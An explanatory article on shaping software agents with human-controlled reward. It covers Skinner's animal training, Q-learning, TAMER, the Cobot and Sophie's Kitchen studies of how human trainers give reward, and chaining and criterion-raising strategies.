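# Shaping software agents with rewards controlled by a human trainer

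## What is shaping, and what does it mean for a person to control an agent's reward?

Shaping is a method of animal training in which the trainer first rewards rough attempts at a task, then only better ones, until the animal performs the whole task. Computer scientists have borrowed the method and its name for software agents, which are programs that choose one action after another and adjust their choices to earn a numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this reward, but a person can also control it by watching the agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Like an animal trainer, that person can reward clumsy behaviour at first and only better behaviour later.

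### Skinner's pigeon

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner explained shaping with the example of training a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The pigeon may take hours, days or even weeks to peck the spot by accident, so the trainer starts by rewarding something it already does. She gives it food whenever it turns slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the cage, and soon it turns that way more often. Next she gives it food only when it moves toward the spot, and then requires it to get closer and closer. After that it has to move its head slightly forward, and finally it gets food only when its beak touches the spot. Skinner estimated that the process takes two or three minutes if the pigeon already knows the cage and the food tray.

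Food is a *reinforcer* because it makes the behaviour just before it more frequent. Feeding the bird for some versions of a behaviour and withholding food for others is *differential reinforcement*. The *criterion* is the standard that behaviour must meet at a given stage to get food, and the turn, the approach and the forward movement of the head are *successive approximations* to the peck. *Extinction* is the decline of a behaviour that is no longer reinforced. Shaping is usually defined as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* repeats this definition.

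The procedure works because behaviour varies. A pigeon holds its head at a range of heights. If the trainer feeds it only when it reaches a height that it rarely reaches, the whole range shifts upward, and the trainer can then raise the required height. Lower positions become less common through extinction, though this happens more slowly than food makes the higher ones more common. If the trainer raises the requirement too far, the bird does nothing that earns food, and all of its behaviour undergoes extinction. Skinner saw something similar when he varied how many pecks a pigeon had to make for each piece of food. He could raise the number from ten to fifty to a hundred, but he could not have started at a hundred, and past some limit the bird stopped pecking.

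A person can shape behavior without intending to. Skinner described a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests and answers the loud ones. Once she gets used to the louder voice, she responds only when the child is louder still, and the child ends up whining.

Skinner wrote about successive approximations before he had shaped an animal by hand. In his earlier experiments, an apparatus had delivered the food. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, places the first shaping by hand on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill in 1943. According to Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon there to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article where Skinner explained how to make a dog lift its head. The reader was to sight a horizontal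 line on the far wall, reward the dog whenever its head rose above the line, and choose a higher line once that happened often. A skeptical writer from *LOOK* magazine brought him a young Dalmatian. Skinner put stripes on the wall, used the photographer's flash to signal each piece of meat, and had the dog running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson thinks he was lucky, since Dalmatians jump readily and the stripes probably gave the dog something to aim at.

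The pigeon is a weaker example of shaping than the dog. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, who lit up a key and then delivered grain whatever the bird did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons will come to peck at a light that predicts food without anyone raising a criterion, so a peck obtained in three minutes can't be credited entirely to the trainer. Skinner himself acknowledged that the peck seems to appear already formed. The rising line on the wall avoids this problem because each new height differs only slightly from the last.

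### Reward as a number

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies reward-driven agents, a number takes the place of the food. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid world that illustrates the basic terms. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are moves to neighbouring cells. After each move it receives a *reward* of +1 at the goal, −200 in a lava pit, or 0 anywhere else. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each cell.

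The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the goal on the fourth move has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. A route that takes eight moves has a return of about 0.48, so the agent prefers the shorter one. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward. When it is four moves from the goal, every safe move is worth zero, so it has no reason to prefer one over another.

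Shaping agents with rewards assumes that whatever we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Abel and Herrmann (2025) present this assumption as the reward hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture.

How does the agent find a good policy? One standard method is Q-learning, whose update rule Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it shifts the entry toward the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the best move from the new state s′:

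$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here α, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. If every entry starts at zero, the agent at first has no reason to prefer any move, so it wanders until it happens to reach the goal. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the move that took it there gets 0.5. On the next run along the same route, the move before that one gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the run after, the move before *that* gets about 0.1. Information about the goal spreads back one cell per run. Like a pigeon whose trainer waits for a complete peck, the agent learns nothing about the goal until it first reaches it by chance, and in this grid it may well learn about the lava first.

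### Where the key press goes

A person watching the grid can press a key to respond to a single move, long before the agent reaches the goal. The program turns the key press into a number, such as +1 or −1, called *human reward*.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) replace the programmed reward entirely with reward from a human trainer, because they want the trainer to control fully what the agent learns. In the grid, reaching the goal cell would then bring no reward by itself, and the trainer could make a corner the goal instead by rewarding the agent for standing there. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

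Or human reward can join the programmed reward. Knox and Stone describe an earlier agent by Thomaz and Breazeal, in a virtual kitchen, which at every step received the sum of the two numbers. The programmed goal still counts there, and the trainer's key presses can help it along or pull against it. Knox and Stone, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, put the two in sequence, with the person's feedback first and the programmed reward afterwards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a problem like the grid.)

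Abel and colleagues describe a tighter form of control, in which a person checks each of the agent's moves on the grid before it takes effect. If the agent tries to step into lava, the person blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no information about whether a reward came from the lava or the person.

A trainer who controls the reward can also shape in Skinner's sense. At first she rewards any move toward the goal. When most moves go that way, she rewards only moves into the last few cells, and finally only arrival. Whether the agent keeps making the early moves depends on its discount factor, γ. An agent with γ well above 0 keeps making them because they lead to a later reward, but an agent with γ = 0 that treats silence as a reward of zero will gradually stop making them once the trainer no longer rewards them directly.

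### Three meanings of one word

In most of reinforcement learning, "shaping" means adding a supplementary reward F to the task's own reward R so that the agent learns faster from R + F. *Additive reward shaping* is a clearer name for this. Much of the research called "shaping" does not raise the criterion for reward as the agent learns. Its link to animal training is mostly historical. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), for example, cites Skinner as the inspiration but defines reward shaping as the sum R + F.

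Additive reward shaping doesn't need a trainer or stages. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a simulated person has to learn to walk to a goal cell in a grid and earns a reward only on arrival. To speed up learning, the designers add a bonus based on the distance to the goal, so a step closer earns roughly +1 and a step away roughly −1. The bonus is potential-based, so it doesn't change the best policy. It is computed without anyone watching, and the formula stays the same as the learner improves.

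A person can also supply the supplementary reward. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) trains a model to predict a user's feedback on stretches of behaviour, multiplies the model's output by a weight λ and adds the result to the programmed reward. The more often the user marks a behaviour as undesirable over successive rounds, the larger the penalty becomes. The reward therefore changes during training because negative feedback accumulates, not because the standard rises as the agent improves.

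Other authors use "shaping" for any training of an agent by human reward. The thesis *Learning from human-generated reward* calls this *interactive shaping* and requires only that a trainer watch the agent and give feedback that the system maps to numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses "interactive agent shaping" for real-time feedback of this kind, and *Robot Learning from Feedback* (Broekens, 2011) lists "shaping" as a synonym for robots learning from human feedback. Najar and Chetouani use the word most broadly, for any mechanism that integrates human advice into learning.

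Knox and Stone say in a footnote that they use "shaping" as animal trainers do, to mean rewarding successively better approximations of the desired behavior. They note that other researchers in their field more often use the word for a combined reward signal, which TAMER avoids. The definition in their main text is broader. It requires only training through positive and negative signals, so it would include a trainer who demands the same perfect move throughout. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they say they have not tested this.

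A paper with "shaping" in its title may not describe a trainer raising the criterion for reward. The three practices can also overlap. A trainer who uses key presses to add to a programmed reward, and who gets stricter as the agent improves, is doing all three.

### Shaping and curricula

A *curriculum* is an ordering of tasks or starting points from easy to hard. It changes the task, while shaping changes what earns reward. In the grid, a designer using a curriculum might start the agent one cell from the goal, then two cells, then four, and give a reward of +1 each time it arrives. A trainer using shaping would leave the start where it was and reward partial progress. In a larger example of a curriculum from Abel and colleagues, engineers move a household robot from simulation to practice environments and then to real houses.

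Dog training shows how similar the two can be. Peterson remarks that a modern trainer would first teach the dog to touch a target and then move the target up the wall, and he guesses this would have taken five or ten minutes instead of Skinner's twenty. The dog always earns its treat for touching the target, but the task gets harder. This looks more like a curriculum than like Skinner's rising line, even though the dog learns the same behavior.

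Researchers also combine task order with extra reward. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) give an agent a series of relatively easy tasks. The agent learns from these tasks to estimate intermediate rewards, and the estimates speed up its learning on harder tasks. The order of tasks is a curriculum, and the estimates are a form of additive reward shaping. The method doesn't involve a person judging the agent or a gradual rise in the criterion for reward.

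### Why let a person supply the reward?

One reason is that the goal may be hard to program. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward function written in advance has to give the right number for every state the agent might reach, and *Unpacking Reward Shaping* notes that most practical algorithms need a lot of reward engineering to solve a challenging task. A person watching the agent only has to judge the situations that come up, and she doesn't have to be able to do the task herself. Knox and Stone give the example of simulated helicopter flight, where a demonstration takes an expert pilot but a much less skilled observer may still be able to tell good flying from bad.

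Many of the people who will want to teach an agent can't write code, but they can press a key to reward it, and they can change their minds about which behaviour to reward. *Learning from human-generated reward* contrasts this with agents that learn only from a programmed signal, for which the best behaviour stays the same until somebody reprograms the signal.

The remaining reason is speed. In 2010 Knox and Stone, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, compared a human-trained Tetris player with several programs that learned from the game's own reward. By its third game, the human-trained agent was clearing about 66 lines on average. One of the other programs, a genetic algorithm, showed no learning until game 500 but reached a peak of 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Human training therefore gave the agent a fast start, but its final play was far below the best. Knox and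 Stone had expected such a limit, because an agent that learns only from its trainer has only the trainer's information to use.

Abel and colleagues warn that a live trainer also faces a huge amount of work and can slow training unacceptably. For their own experiments, they wrote programs to stand in for the person.

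## Which software agents have people trained by reward, and how did the trainers behave?

From late 1996, people with a home computer could buy the game *Creatures* and train its software agents by stroking or slapping them. Over the next ten years, researchers shaped robots with methods from animal training, put a trainable program into a busy chat room, and asked volunteers to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The last two projects produced detailed logs of what people rewarded, and in both, people used reward in ways that didn't fit the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning.

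### Virtual pets

In the game *Creatures*, the player looks after small two-legged animals, and the mouse pointer appears as a human hand. The player can use the hand to move objects, wave to attract an animal's attention, stroke the animal as a reward or slap it as a punishment. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), the technical paper on the game, explains how the animals learn.

Each animal has a network of about 1,000 simulated neurons. Sixteen of them stand for actions, such as walking west, and the animal performs the action whose neuron fires most strongly. Learning changes the connections to these sixteen neurons from a much larger group that responds to combinations of things the animal senses. A connection becomes sensitive to reward and punishment when it carries a signal to an action neuron that is firing. The sensitivity fades gradually, so feedback that comes a little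 late can still change the right connection. A simulated Reward chemical strengthens sensitive connections that promote the action, and a Punishment chemical strengthens those that inhibit it.

Changes in the animals' drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, also produce these chemicals. Anything that lowers a drive produces Reward, and anything that raises one produces Punishment, so food rewards a hungry animal but not a full one. A player's stroke or slap presumably acts through the same chemistry. If so, when a player slaps a hungry animal for eating, the slap has to outweigh the reward from the food.

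Each connection also has two weights. The short-term weight reacts strongly to a single reward or punishment and then drifts back toward the long-term weight, which changes slowly. An animal slapped once for an action therefore avoids it for a while, but only repeated slaps make it avoid the action permanently.

A player could shape an animal in Skinner's sense, for example by stroking it at first for walking toward a ball and later only for touching the ball. The game doesn't require shaping, and Grand and colleagues didn't measure how players gave rewards. They wrote before the game's release and said that sales figures would be their results. They thought the animals appeared to learn. But when some animals seemed to cooperate over a ball, Grand and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this the observer had imagined. They also mention *Dogz* and *Catz*, two earlier products with virtual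 pets that users could train to do simple tricks.

### Methods from animal training

Other researchers started from the trainer's procedure. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, wrote a computer model of shaping by successive approximations and ran it on a mobile robot. The robot started with innate behaviours, each made up of actions and the conditions that enable them, and the trainer gradually changed these into new behaviours with well-timed rewards. Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, trained a robot named Amelia, which had a gripper and a colour camera, on several tasks. All the tasks were variations on pursuing an object, and Amelia already had some behaviour that the trainer could reward.

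In *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, Touretzky and Saksida (1997) argue that simple reinforcement learning leaves out several features of animal learning, including changes over time in what earns reward. They tested their model on the delayed match-to-sample task, in which an animal sees a sample, waits, and then picks the matching item. In simulation, the model learned the task in stages similar to those seen in rats and monkeys.

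Dog trainers often use a clicker. They pair its sound with food (a *primary reinforcer*) until the click works as a reward by itself (a *secondary reinforcer*), and then click at the exact moment the dog does something right. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) adapted the method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, and argued that it was a promising way to teach a pet robot unusual behaviours and sequences of actions.

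The European patent *Autonomous robot* (2006) gives an example of clicker training for robots. To teach a robot to dig, the trainer splits the behaviour into three responses, SIT, HELLO (presumably a raised paw) and DIG. She uses the secondary reinforcer repeatedly to lead the robot from one response to the next, and gives the primary reinforcer only when the robot digs, so that it retains the finished behaviour. The criterion for the secondary reinforcer rises during training, while the criterion for the primary reinforcer stays the same. *Training of autonomous robots*, a related American patent, draws on pet training because its inventors thought that teaching a robot a complex behaviour posed much the same problems as teaching an animal.

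Animated characters have also learned from a trainer's rewards. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built clicker training into the software behind an animated creature. Bruce Blumberg, one of Yoon's co-authors, then worked with other colleagues on a virtual dog that people could train with a clicker. Their paper, *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002), combines reinforcement learning techniques with insights from animal training so that a character can learn in real time.

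Someone who picks up a clicker usually has a finished behaviour in mind. The people who rewarded Cobot had mostly come to chat.

### Cobot in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world that opened in 1990. Its users move between rooms and type verbs to speak, wave or hug. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that connected to LambdaMOO like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. The program could already answer questions about who talked to whom, which had made it popular. The researchers wanted it to speak up unprompted and to learn from the users what was worth saying.

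Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It had four ways of raising a topic, such as reading out a sentence from the sports pages of the *Boston Globe*. It also had two ways of starting a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in.

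Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. A hug also counted as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but with smaller values. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) point out in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, a longer account of the project, that users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before doing so had any effect on it. The program credited all feedback to the most recent of its nine kinds of action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Sometimes this credited the wrong action. If a user hugged Cobot for a good answer to a question, the program credited the hug to whatever Cobot had last said unprompted.

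Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. The researchers designed it this way partly because people have different tastes and partly because they expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback. With one shared policy, those few would have decided how Cobot behaved toward everyone. Separate policies also kept each learning problem small, which mattered because Cobot got fewer than 700 training examples a month and the researchers thought users would soon stop training it if they saw no effect.

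Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. Roughly one action in twenty got any response. Of these users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 responded 50 times or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, responded 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

For the great majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback, and some may also have lacked firm preferences. User M clearly had firm preferences, and Cobot's policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, compared with 0.11 for each of the nine actions under random choice. The policy for User S, another dedicated trainer, chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38 after feedback on only 69 actions. User S's rewards and punishments totalled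 about 106 in absolute value, or 1.5 per action, so User S must often have rewarded or punished the same action more than once. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted toward that user's preferences, and it shifted back after the user left.

A few users wanted different things in different situations. User O disliked roll calls most when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was generally alone, and trained it there, showing different preferences than in the Living Room.

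Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of a reinforcement learning agent's success, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that users value novelty, so a joke they once rewarded may later irritate them. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. Isbell and colleagues support the second explanation with Users M and S, who both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

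That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the feedback from Users M and S would have fallen in the same way if they had got tired of training Cobot. It does count against the idea that they came to dislike Cobot's behavior, because the total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments as positive, also fell. If punishments had been replacing rewards one for one, the total would have held steady. Either way, the average reward was a poor measure of success, since it fell for the users whose preferences Cobot had learned best.

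If Isbell and colleagues are right, reward declined because satisfied users stopped giving it once they had what they wanted. The decline could be mistaken for a rising criterion, where trainers withhold reward until the agent does better. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two from the missing reward alone.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people give rewards. They list the virtual dog, the clicker-trained AIBO and Cobot among earlier systems that used a person's reward as an extra input to the reward function. They say most of this work treated human reward like any other signal from the environment and assumed that people would give it in the way the algorithm was designed for. They built a video game to test this assumption.

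The game is the virtual kitchen that Knox and Stone later contrasted with their own method. A simulated robot named Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has around 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. If Sophie does something disastrous, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the program sends a reward of −1 and starts again.

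Sophie learns by ordinary Q-learning, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. At that discount factor, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is discounted to about 0.06 for a move ten steps earlier, so feedback along the way can help a great deal. The trainer drags the mouse up to give a positive reward or down to give a negative one, anywhere between −1 and 1. The robot doesn't wait for the trainer, and if she sends several rewards during one of its moves, only the latest counts.

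The trainer can also click on an object to show that her reward is about that object. The learning algorithm treats such a reward exactly like a general one. The researchers included the feature only to find out what people meant by their rewards.

Eighteen people played, some of whom knew a lot about machine learning and others very little. The researchers told them they could only send Sophie feedback, not instructions. Each person trained Sophie for as long as seemed necessary, then watched it try to bake alone, and was paid $5 to $10 depending on how far it got. Seventeen succeeded. A software error interrupted four participants, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

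### Rewards for what the agent should do next

In reinforcement learning, a reward always refers to what has already happened, but many of the participants used it to try to guide what Sophie did next. Object rewards meant as feedback would have gone to the object Sophie had just used, yet eight people gave that object fewer than half of their object rewards.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked for a case with only one reasonable interpretation. When Sophie is facing the shelf and the bowl there is empty, the agent has done nothing with the bowl that deserves praise, so a positive reward for the bowl has to mean "use this next". The same holds for the empty tray. The researchers call these *anticipatory rewards*. Fifteen of the eighteen participants gave them, and for well over half of the group they made up a substantial share of all rewards to the bowl and tray. In interviews, many participants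 said they had been trying to show Sophie which object to use.

If Sophie has just turned to face the shelf when the trainer sends an anticipatory reward of +1 by clicking on the bowl, Q-learning credits the reward to the turn. If every entry in the table started at zero, the entry for turning toward the shelf is now 0.3 and the entry for picking up the bowl is still zero. Next time Sophie will be more likely to turn toward the shelf, but once there it will be no more likely than before to choose the bowl over the spoon. Perhaps anticipatory rewards didn't ruin the training because the action they reinforced, though the wrong one, had often brought the robot to the right place.

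It's hard to say how common anticipatory reward is in general, because clicking on an object is a natural way to point and the participants had no other way to give instructions. The test with the bowl and tray also can't identify general rewards given in anticipation, since they don't indicate which object the trainer had in mind. The experiment does show that people who have only a reward button will use it to give directions, even when the instructions describe it as feedback.

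Thomaz and colleagues responded with a second version of the game that has a separate channel for guidance. The left mouse button still sends feedback, while the right button lets the trainer mark an object before Sophie acts. Sophie then tries to choose an action that involves that object. The guidance therefore affects the next action, as the trainer intended, without changing the value of the last one. In this version Sophie also looks back and forth between objects when several actions seem equally good, which shows the trainer when help would be useful.

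### Why were the trainers so positive?

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation that participants gave more praise because the robot was getting better at cooking. The imbalance matters because an agent that receives mostly positive rewards may gain more by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task.

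One possible explanation is that people treated Sophie as they would a pupil. They may have wanted to encourage it, or felt bad about punishing it. Several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. If this explanation is right, some of the rewards were not evaluations of Sophie's actions, and an algorithm that treats every reward as one will misinterpret them.

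The other explanation is that punishment didn't seem to work. After a negative reward, a Q-learning agent changes a number in its table and carries on without visibly reacting. A trainer might conclude that Sophie was ignoring her and give up on negative rewards. Praise gets no immediate reaction either, but a trainer who praises an action doesn't expect the robot to stop.

The second version of the game was meant to help decide between these explanations. After a negative reward, Sophie now undoes its last action where it can, for example by putting down an object it has just picked up. If people avoid punishment because it seems to have no effect, this change should make them use it more. The new version also lets trainers send general encouragement separately from feedback on an action. If they had been praising Sophie to motivate it, they should now send some of that praise as general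 encouragement instead. Each explanation could be true of different people, or both could be true of the same person.

Another possible reason, which Thomaz and colleagues don't discuss, is that the participants were shaping Sophie and so praised its clumsy early attempts. Early praise alone isn't enough to show this, because we would also need to know whether they stopped rewarding the same actions once Sophie improved. Later research on policy-dependent feedback examined whether trainers do this.

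### More reward as training went on

After reading about Cobot, Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as they got used to training. Instead, the ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward per action, or more. Participants averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session.

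The researchers think that people gave more reward as they worked out how Sophie learned. A Q-learning agent looks almost random while it explores, and its progress becomes visible only when it starts again after a failure. Many participants described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden, large improvements. They said they eventually realised that their feedback was helping even when the robot showed no reaction, and then gave more of it. However, Q-learning benefits more from rewards early in training, when these trainers gave fewer.

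By contrast, many people tried the object rewards at first and later gave them up because they "did not seem to be working". They were right, since clicking on an object made no difference to the learning. Without being told anything about the algorithm, the participants had noticed which signals had an effect and adjusted their behaviour.

Cobot's users gave less feedback over time and Sophie's trainers gave more, but the two situations were very different. LambdaMOO users were unpaid and could reward Cobot whenever they liked over five months, and for most of them it was a passing amusement. Sophie's trainers had a single session, a clear goal and up to $10 to earn, and they decided when the training was over. If people stop giving rewards once they are satisfied, as Isbell and colleagues believe, Sophie's trainers would have ended the session at that point, so the log would not show a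 decline.

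## How does a trainer move reward toward the harder parts of a task?

Sophie's trainers had to work out for themselves what to reward and when. Animal trainers break this decision into steps. Suppose a trainer wants a rat to press a lever, which it almost never does by chance.

1. Choose a behaviour that already occurs. The rat often turns toward the lever, so the trainer starts there.
2. Reward it every time.
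3. Wait until the rat does it reliably.
4. Raise the criterion a little, so that a step toward the lever earns food.
5. Stop rewarding the old form. Turning without stepping now earns nothing.
6. Step back if performance collapses. If the rat wanders off, reward turning again, and then try a smaller increase.

She repeats this cycle for touching the lever, touching it with a paw, and finally pressing it all the way down.

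If the trainer rewarded both turning and stepping, the rat would have no reason to prefer stepping, which takes more effort. Ending the reward for turning also makes the rat's behaviour more varied for a while, which gives the trainer new movements to choose from.

A trainer has to decide how reliable the behaviour must be before she moves on. Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, simulate a trainer who estimates the learner's success rate, giving recent attempts more weight, and moves on when the estimate passes a threshold. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* uses a different rule in a model of people learning to aim at a target, which starts large and shrinks each time the average reward levels off. If a learner is stuck at 40% success, this rule makes the task harder, whereas a trainer using a threshold of 80% would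 not move on.

The aiming model also changes only one source of difficulty at a time, shrinking the target while the others stay fixed. Suppose half of a learner's attempts meet a new speed standard, half meet a new accuracy standard, and speed and accuracy are independent. Raising one standard leaves half of the attempts earning reward, while raising both leaves a quarter. When both are raised, a learner that gets no reward also can't tell whether it was too slow or too inaccurate.

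An animal can go back to an earlier step fairly easily. According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025), an animal suppresses a behaviour that no longer earns reward but doesn't forget it, and the behaviour can return quickly once the reward does. Artificial neural networks don't easily reproduce this. In a simple Q-learning agent, the only record of the old behaviour is a number in a table, and extinction overwrites that number.

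### Tasks with several actions in order

Some tasks, like Sophie's cake, take several different actions in order. A trainer can teach them by *chaining*, which means training one action and then adding the one next to it in the sequence. She can't get from filling the bowl to stirring by raising a single standard, because stirring isn't a better version of filling.

In *forward chaining*, the trainer starts with the first action. She rewards Sophie for filling the bowl, then only if Sophie also stirs, until only the finished cake earns a reward. In *backward chaining*, she starts with the last action. At first the batter is already on the tray, and Sophie only has to put it in the oven. Next time the batter is still in the bowl, so Sophie has to complete two actions to get the reward.

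Forward chaining is a form of shaping, but backward chaining is closer to a curriculum because it changes where the learner starts. It also requires a trainer who can place the learner partway through the task. This is easy in a simulated kitchen, but Tong and colleagues avoid methods that depend on such control because they want procedures that also work with animals.

The choice affects how much a Q-learning agent keeps of what it has already learned. For example, suppose forward chaining has raised the value of the first action to 1, and the trainer now rewards only the second action. Under the update rule from the first section, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of the first action halves each time the agent takes it while the second action still has no value. If the agent finds the second action on the fourth attempt, the value of the first has fallen to about 0.06. It rises to about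 0.26 on the next attempt because the update now includes part of the second action's value.

With backward chaining, the last action still earns its reward and keeps its value of 1. The first time the agent takes the correct action before it, that earlier action's value rises from 0 to 0.45. This works only if γ is above 0.

### Five actions with four choices each

Suppose a task takes five correct actions in order, with four choices at each step, and an attempt ends at the first mistake. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)⁵, so a reward given only at the end arrives once in 1,024 attempts on average.

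Now suppose the trainer uses forward chaining. The agent needs four attempts on average to find the first action. If it then performs that action without error, it needs another four to find the second. At that rate, it needs an average of 20 attempts to find all five actions.

Real learners make mistakes on actions they have already learned. If each learned action succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts to find action *n* is

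$$\frac{4}{p^{\,n-1}}$$

At 90% reliability per action, the agent gets through the first four actions on 66% of attempts. It then needs about 6.1 attempts for the fifth action alone, instead of 4.

| Reliability of each learned action | Attempts to find the fifth action | Attempts to find all five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 20 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 25 |
| 50% | 64 | 124 |

These figures measure the time to first reward at each stage. Learning may take longer, because a single reward may not make an action reliable. The table does not include the number of attempts needed to reach 90%.

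An agent rewarded only at the end also has to keep learning after its first reward. Suppose it uses Q-learning, always takes the action with the highest value, and chooses at random when values are equal. Its first success gives value only to the last action, so it still has to guess the other four, which takes another 256 attempts on average. Each further success gives value to the action before, and the remaining guesses take 64, 16 and 4 attempts. In total, the agent makes about 1,364 attempts before all five actions have any value.

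### Raising the criterion too soon or too late

The bottom row of the table shows the cost of moving on too soon. It still assumes that the agent never gets worse at what it has learned. Tong and colleagues drop this assumption in their simulations, where the learner has to perform a sequence of actions and a teacher program moves the reward one action later at a time. The learner's chance of taking the correct action at step *i* is

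$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i + \varepsilon)}}$$

Here *q* starts at zero and changes with reward, while ε is a fixed number that represents how likely the learner was to take the action before training. With four equally likely choices, ε is about −1.1, which gives each one a 25% chance.

When the trainer moves the reward from the fifth action to the sixth, the learner performs the first five correctly and then usually fails. Those failures lower the value of the fifth action, then the fourth, and so on toward the start. If the learner finds the sixth action soon enough, the new reward raises these values again. Otherwise, the values fall across the whole sequence and the learner has to start again.

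In these simulations, a teacher that only ever moved the reward forward failed abruptly once the learner's initial chance of choosing the correct action at each step fell below about 15%. The five-action example is safely above this threshold. Six equally likely choices would be just above it, and seven would be below. The exact threshold presumably depends on details such as the learning rate, so 15% may not apply in other settings.

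Tong and colleagues then used a planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal teacher, which repeatedly returned the learner to easier stages. They turned this into a simpler rule, in which the teacher raises the criterion when the success rate is high, keeps it the same when the rate is low but improving, and lowers it when the rate starts to fall. A learner whose success rate is 30% and rising stays at the same stage, while one whose rate has dropped from 60% to 30% gets an easier one. Researchers who train mice to run down a virtual corridor, which can take months, already do something similar by hand and often return a confused mouse to the previous stage.

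A trainer can also be too cautious. Tong and colleagues note that very small increases in difficulty waste time because the teacher has to test the learner at every stage. Waiting too long before each increase also slows training when the trainer is refining a single movement, because the movement she wants next can become rarer. Suppose one in five of the rat's touches on the lever uses a paw. If the trainer starts requiring a paw now, she will wait about five touches for the first one that counts. If she keeps rewarding nose touches until only one in a hundred uses a paw, she will wait about a hundred. This problem doesn't arise in a chain of actions, because the next action happens in a new situation and practising the earlier ones doesn't make it rarer.

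### Rewarding less often

Once the learner performs the whole task, the trainer can *thin* the reward by giving it for only some correct performances. In *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, rats pressed a lever for water. In the trials where presses were rewarded, every press earned water for the first five days, one press in two on average for the next three days, and one in four after that. Therapists also thin rewards. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* covers children with autism who tend to run off. In one treatment, following instructions without running off was rewarded every time at first, and later every tenth time.

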